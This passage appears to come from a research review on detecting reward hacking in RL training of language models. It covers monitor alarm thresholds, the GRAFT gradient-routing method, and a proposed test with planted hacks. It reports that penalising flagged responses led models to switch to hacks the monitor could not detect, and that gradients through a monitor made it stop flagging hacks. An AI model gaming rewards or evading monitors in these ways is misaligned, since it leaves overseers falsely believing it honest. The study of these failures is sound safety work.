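The number of flags per batch is more reliable than any single flag. If the developer sets the alarm at 35 flags per batch, a model that doesn't hack would trigger it in fewer than 2 per cent of 1,700-step runs, assuming flags are independent. In the two-response model, the expected number of flags reaches 35 when about 4 per cent of responses are hacks. This happens 7 steps after hacks make up 1 per cent of responses and 16 steps before they make up half. In practice, responses to the same prompt tend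 to be flagged together, so the developer should set the threshold using runs without hacking.

F1 scores don't help much in choosing a threshold, because they depend on how common hacks are. A useless detector that flagged every response would have an F1 of 0.89 if 80 per cent were hacks and 0.18 if 10 per cent were. The false-alarm rate per run and the hack rate at the time of the alarm are more informative for a training monitor.

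TRACE takes its threshold from the model's average score before training, so it needs no labelled hacks. This works if honest training leaves the score unchanged, as it did in the TRACE experiments. Gradient cosines are less suited to this method because they can change during successful training. In the helpfulness and harmlessness runs described earlier, they became negative late in training in the two most successful versions, so a threshold based on the initial model could raise a false alarm.

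An early rise in hacking may also reverse without intervention. In the analysis by Li and colleagues, a shared wrong answer tends to spread when the weighted share of prompts that accept it is above the model's pass rate. The pass rate rises during training, so the same answer can spread at first and decline later. In that case, an early alarm would detect a real hack that was going to decline anyway, and a developer who stopped the run in response would never find that out.

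### Training against a monitor

Penalising the hacking that a monitor detects can teach a model to avoid detection. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with a monitor that could detect only one of several hacks. When they penalised flagged responses, the model stopped using that hack but used an undetected one in about 26 per cent of responses, so a developer relying on the monitor would have wrongly concluded that the model was honest.

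Their alternative, GRAFT, leaves the rewards unchanged and sends the gradients of flagged responses into a separate adapter. Unflagged responses update both this adapter and a second one, which the model keeps. After training, the developer deletes the first adapter. GRAFT reduced all types of hacking to nearly zero, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before training. When the researchers instead updated both adapters on every response, the model still hacked in 22 per cent of cases after the deletion.

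GRAFT separates gradients by a monitor's verdict. As with a split by objective, Adam would cancel the changes in gradient size that the routing creates, so Ward and colleagues calculate its second moment from the unrouted gradients. The method can fail if hacks crowd out honest responses, if useful skills end up in the deleted adapter, or if undetected hacks have little in common with the detected ones. The researchers chose environments where penalties were known to fail, so their results don't show how often penalties fail in practice.

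Ustaomeroglu and Qu first added a monitor's score directly to the loss, which let gradients flow through the monitor into the model. By step 720, the monitor no longer flagged known hacking responses fed through the trained model. They then instead used the monitor only to lower the rewards of flagged text. Hacking stayed near zero in three runs of 720 steps, and the monitor still detected nearly all the known hacks.

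The lower rewards worked here but failed in the experiment by Ward and colleagues, probably because this monitor covered all the known types of hack. The hacking rates come from rules that look for known patterns in the final answer, so a new type of hack could have escaped both the monitor and the evaluation.

The same risk applies to measures of gradient conflict. If training changes the reward weights or removes opposing components whenever two gradients conflict, low conflict no longer shows that the rewards favour the same behaviour. Filtering has a similar effect because the hacks a filter misses stay in the training data. In six small environments, Ward and colleagues found that removing flagged responses still left models hacking in undetected ways. Developers should therefore keep at least one monitor and one set of test prompts that they don't use for any training decision.

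### Testing per-objective gradients on planted hacks

None of these studies tested whether gradients separated by reward can detect a hack early. A direct test would train models with several rewards and plant a known hack in most of the runs. A true reward, which neither the training nor any monitor could use, would identify the hacked responses. The runs would need five conditions:

- **Rewards that disagree.** The hack raises one reward and lowers another on the same responses.
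- **Harm on other prompts.** The hack raises one reward on its own prompts and makes the model worse on a second reward's prompts, where the covariance between the two isn't available.
- **One flawed reward.** The accuracy check accepts some wrong answers, and the number of prompts that accept the same one varies between runs.
- **Every reward satisfied.** Hacked and honest responses get equal scores on all the rewards.
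- **No hack.** Some of these runs reward a harmless new habit, such as a different notation, to test whether a monitor reacts to any rapid change.

Hacks should make up at most 1 per cent of responses at the start. Each condition needs many random seeds, because the onset of hacking varies between identical runs in SimHack's data. The software would save response sketches at every step so the researchers could later compute gradients by objective, by cluster or both. As in the fair comparison outlined earlier, no monitor would influence training, and held-out evaluations would get as much compute as the gradient measurements.

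The main result would be the lead time, the number of steps between a monitor's alarm and the point where hacks make up 10 per cent of responses. An alarm after that point would have a negative lead time. The researchers should also report the hack rate at the time of the alarm, and repeat the analysis with SimHack's threshold of 50 per cent.

The researchers should choose thresholds on one set of clean runs so that every monitor has the same false-alarm rate, then check them on another set. If a monitor raises no alarm in 60 new clean runs, they can be 95 per cent confident that its false-alarm rate is below 5 per cent per run. They should count false alarms separately for runs with the harmless habit, since a monitor may rarely raise them on ordinary clean runs but often raise them on these.

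The researchers should compare the separated gradients with reward curves, covariances, response length, entropy, KL and the total gradient norm, as well as with TRACE, GRIFT and an activation monitor. They could start with the signals that need only scores and text, because the SimHack team plans to release the responses, rewards and hack labels from its 325 runs.

If the reasoning above is right, per-objective gradients should work best when the hack causes harm on other prompts. When the rewards disagree on the same responses, the reward curves will probably raise an alarm at least as early as the gradients. With a single flawed reward, splitting gradients by objective should help only when combined with GRIFT's clusters. When the hack satisfies every reward, the split should raise alarms no more often than in clean runs. If it did raise more, the researchers would need to check whether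 the extra alarms came from the hack or only from how fast the model was changing.
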